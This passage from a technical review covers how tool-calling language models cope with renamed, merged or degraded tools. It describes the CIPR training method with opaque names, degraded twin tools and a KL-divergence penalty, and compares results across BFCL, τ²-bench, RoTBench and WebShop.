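The gains from training on varied interfaces carry over to new combinations of the changes seen in training, but not to new kinds of change. This suggests that the model did not learn to read any schema closely, since that should have helped with new kinds of change too.

Some of their other runs don't fit this conclusion. Supervised training on transactions alone raised success with a single merged tool from 37% to 75% and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%, without lowering success on the original schema. All three schemas require the model to stop calling functions by their original names, so practice with one may help with the others. But training on schema discovery alone lowered success on the original schema by 16 points. Whether a gain carries over seems to depend on which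 habit the schema corrects, perhaps more than on the number of schemas in the training data.

The gains are much smaller on existing benchmarks. On versions of four benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning with mixed data raised scores by an average of 3 points on schemas used in training and 0.3 points on other schemas. Scores with merged tools rose by 21 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, but by only 1 point on BFCL. These tests discard invalid calls without telling the model, so a model that learned to recover from rejected calls cannot use that skill.

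### Penalizing different choices

The methods so far score each example separately. A model can therefore learn a different habit for every interface in its training data. Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, or CIPR, which Tajdini and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead compares the model's choices on two versions of the same task. It has three steps:

1. **Opaque names.** Every tool becomes "function_01", "function_02" and so on, and the parameters receive similar names. Descriptions stay the same. This also happens when the model is in use, where an adapter translates its calls back to the real names.
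2. **Degraded twins.** A second version of the list adds a worse copy of each tool. The copy's description might say that it is deprecated or slower, or its parameters might lack something the task needs. All tools receive new opaque names and a new order.
3. **A penalty for disagreement.** The model should choose the same tool in both versions, whatever its name or position. Training penalizes it when its probabilities differ.

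The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *a* runs over the tools and the option of making no call. The probabilities *q* come from the first version, which serves as the reference, and *p* from the changed one. Suppose the model is asked for the temperature in London and gives these probabilities:

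| | Current temperature | Past temperatures | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, *q* | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Changed names, *p* | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.15} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx -0.235 + 0.494 + 0 = 0.259$$

or about 0.26 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two rows were the same. Training moves *p* towards *q* and holds *q* fixed for this step, so the reference doesn't drift towards the worse choice.

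CIPR calculates this penalty in two ways. The first keeps one response fixed, changes only the tool names in it, and compares the probabilities at each decision. The second lets the model write four responses to each version and compares the averages, because a list with added twins may call for different reasoning. Both penalties join the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}}$$

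where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are small weights. A twin doesn't exist in the reference version, so its reference probability is zero and the logarithm would be infinite. Tajdini and colleagues use a tiny positive number, 10<sup>−12</sup>, instead. A twin with a probability of 0.1 then adds about 2.5 nats, nearly ten times the whole divergence in the example. The penalty covers only the choice of tool, so the model learns arguments from the task loss alone.

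### What each part of CIPR contributes

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on BFCL tasks with changes that they had kept out of training. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent, were:

| Training | Names in the test | Unchanged tasks | Typos and distractors | Cost and speed, stated preference | Cost and speed, no stated preference | Average of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement | original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
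| Ordinary reinforcement | opaque | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 |
| Varied interfaces | opaque | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| Varied interfaces and penalty | opaque | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 |

The total gain is 15.5 points. Opaque names account for 8.9 points without any change to the training, varied interfaces add 4.7, and the penalty adds 1.9. Opaque names help partly because the familiar name belongs to the worse tool in the cost and speed tests. With Qwen3.5-4B, opaque names alone lower the average from 76.4% to 73.4%. Adding varied interfaces raises it to 79.7%, and adding the penalty raises it further to 80.7%.

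The degraded twins contribute more to accuracy than the penalty does. Removing them lowers Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53.6% to 48.1% when the user states a preference. If the training lists contain just one added tool, the model learns to rely on position, scoring 70.8% when the right tool comes before its more expensive or slower equivalent and 16.5% when it comes after.

The tests are also not fully independent of the training. Some of the twins are described as slower, and calling a twin counts as a mistake, although Tajdini and colleagues say that training never rewards choosing a cheaper or faster tool. On Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty improves results on the speed tests by about 4 points and on the cost tests by less than 1, so it may mostly reinforce a distinction that the model was already trained on.

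Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On RoTBench's corrupted lists with their original names, Qwen3.5-4B averages 28.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 45.6% after training with varied interfaces, and 43.3% when the penalty is added to varied training. The two versions trained with varied interfaces learned only from opaque names, so this is good evidence that such training can carry over to real names with spelling errors and other corruptions. When the test also uses opaque names, however, adding the penalty lowers the score from 49.0% to 39.7%.

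On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, Qwen3.5-4B does best with ordinary training and the original names, scoring 66.7 on the unchanged interface and 63 to 66 on the changed ones. The CIPR version's score drops less when the interface changes, but it is lower throughout, at 57.3 on the unchanged interface and 55 to 58 on the changed ones. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences of a point or two may not be repeatable.

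### Repairing AgentLM

The penalty also works without reinforcement learning. Tajdini and colleagues applied it to AgentLM-7B, one of the agents whose WebShop score collapses when PIPE renames its actions. The original model acted as the teacher, using the names it knew. A copy of it learned to make the same choices with opaque names and to keep making them when those names changed. The scores were:

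| Names of the two actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "search" and "click" | 78.9 | |
| "find" and "press" | 5.5 | 76.0 |
| Opaque, through the adapter | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| Swapped, so that each suggests the other action | 0 | 0 |

This training brought the agent's score with the synonyms almost back to its original level, so the agent had evidently kept its shopping skill when the names changed.

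The score of 75.7 is puzzling because AgentLM-7B could do the task with opaque names through the adapter before the repair, but scored only 2.4 with meaningless symbols in PIPE. The two tests must differ in more than the names. For example, if the adapter still accepted "search" and "click", a model that kept writing them would do well.

The repair does not extend to swapped names. The agent handles a new name that is accurate or neutral, but when a name contradicts the description, it still follows the name. The same happens on BFCL when users ask for a cheaper or faster tool. With the tools in the same order, the CIPR version of Qwen2.5-3B scores 60.5% with opaque names and 28.7% with the original ones. Training on opaque names never requires a model to reject a misleading one, so CIPR relies on the adapter to keep such names out of the prompt.

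### Supervised or reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training in these experiments. With the same requests, it improved Qwen3-4B more and preserved performance on the schemas that already worked. It also did less damage to how models responded to misleading names in OpenAgent and to runtime errors in AgentRobustBench. Developers who want to train a general model on new tools without making it more fragile have some reason to prefer it.

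But the models in these comparisons also differed in their exposure to errors. During reinforcement learning, a model makes mistakes and sees what happens next. The ordinary traces in OpenAgent contained only successful runs, while the reinforcement learning environment returned error codes. When PAFT added failures and altered names to the traces, most of supervised training's disadvantage disappeared. In the transaction experiment, the benefit for schema discovery disappeared when the environment stopped rejecting invalid calls. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from experience with errors, which supervised data can also provide.

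Reinforcement learning on one interface isn't a reliable remedy either. Qwen3-4B, trained this way on only the original schema, improved by 11 points on the merged tool, the same gain as with supervised training, and still failed most transactions. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's scores on RoTBench, and varying the interfaces during training reversed the loss. The choice of training interfaces seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

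The better method can also depend on the test. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on simulated airline tasks, supervised training beat reinforcement learning by 40 points on new tasks of the same kind but trailed it by 10 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training raised the τ²-bench score by 11 points. The same sequence also helped in the earlier experiment with six schemas. Supervised training alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the original schema from 77% to 70%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 81%, and success with transactions rose from 50% to 67%.
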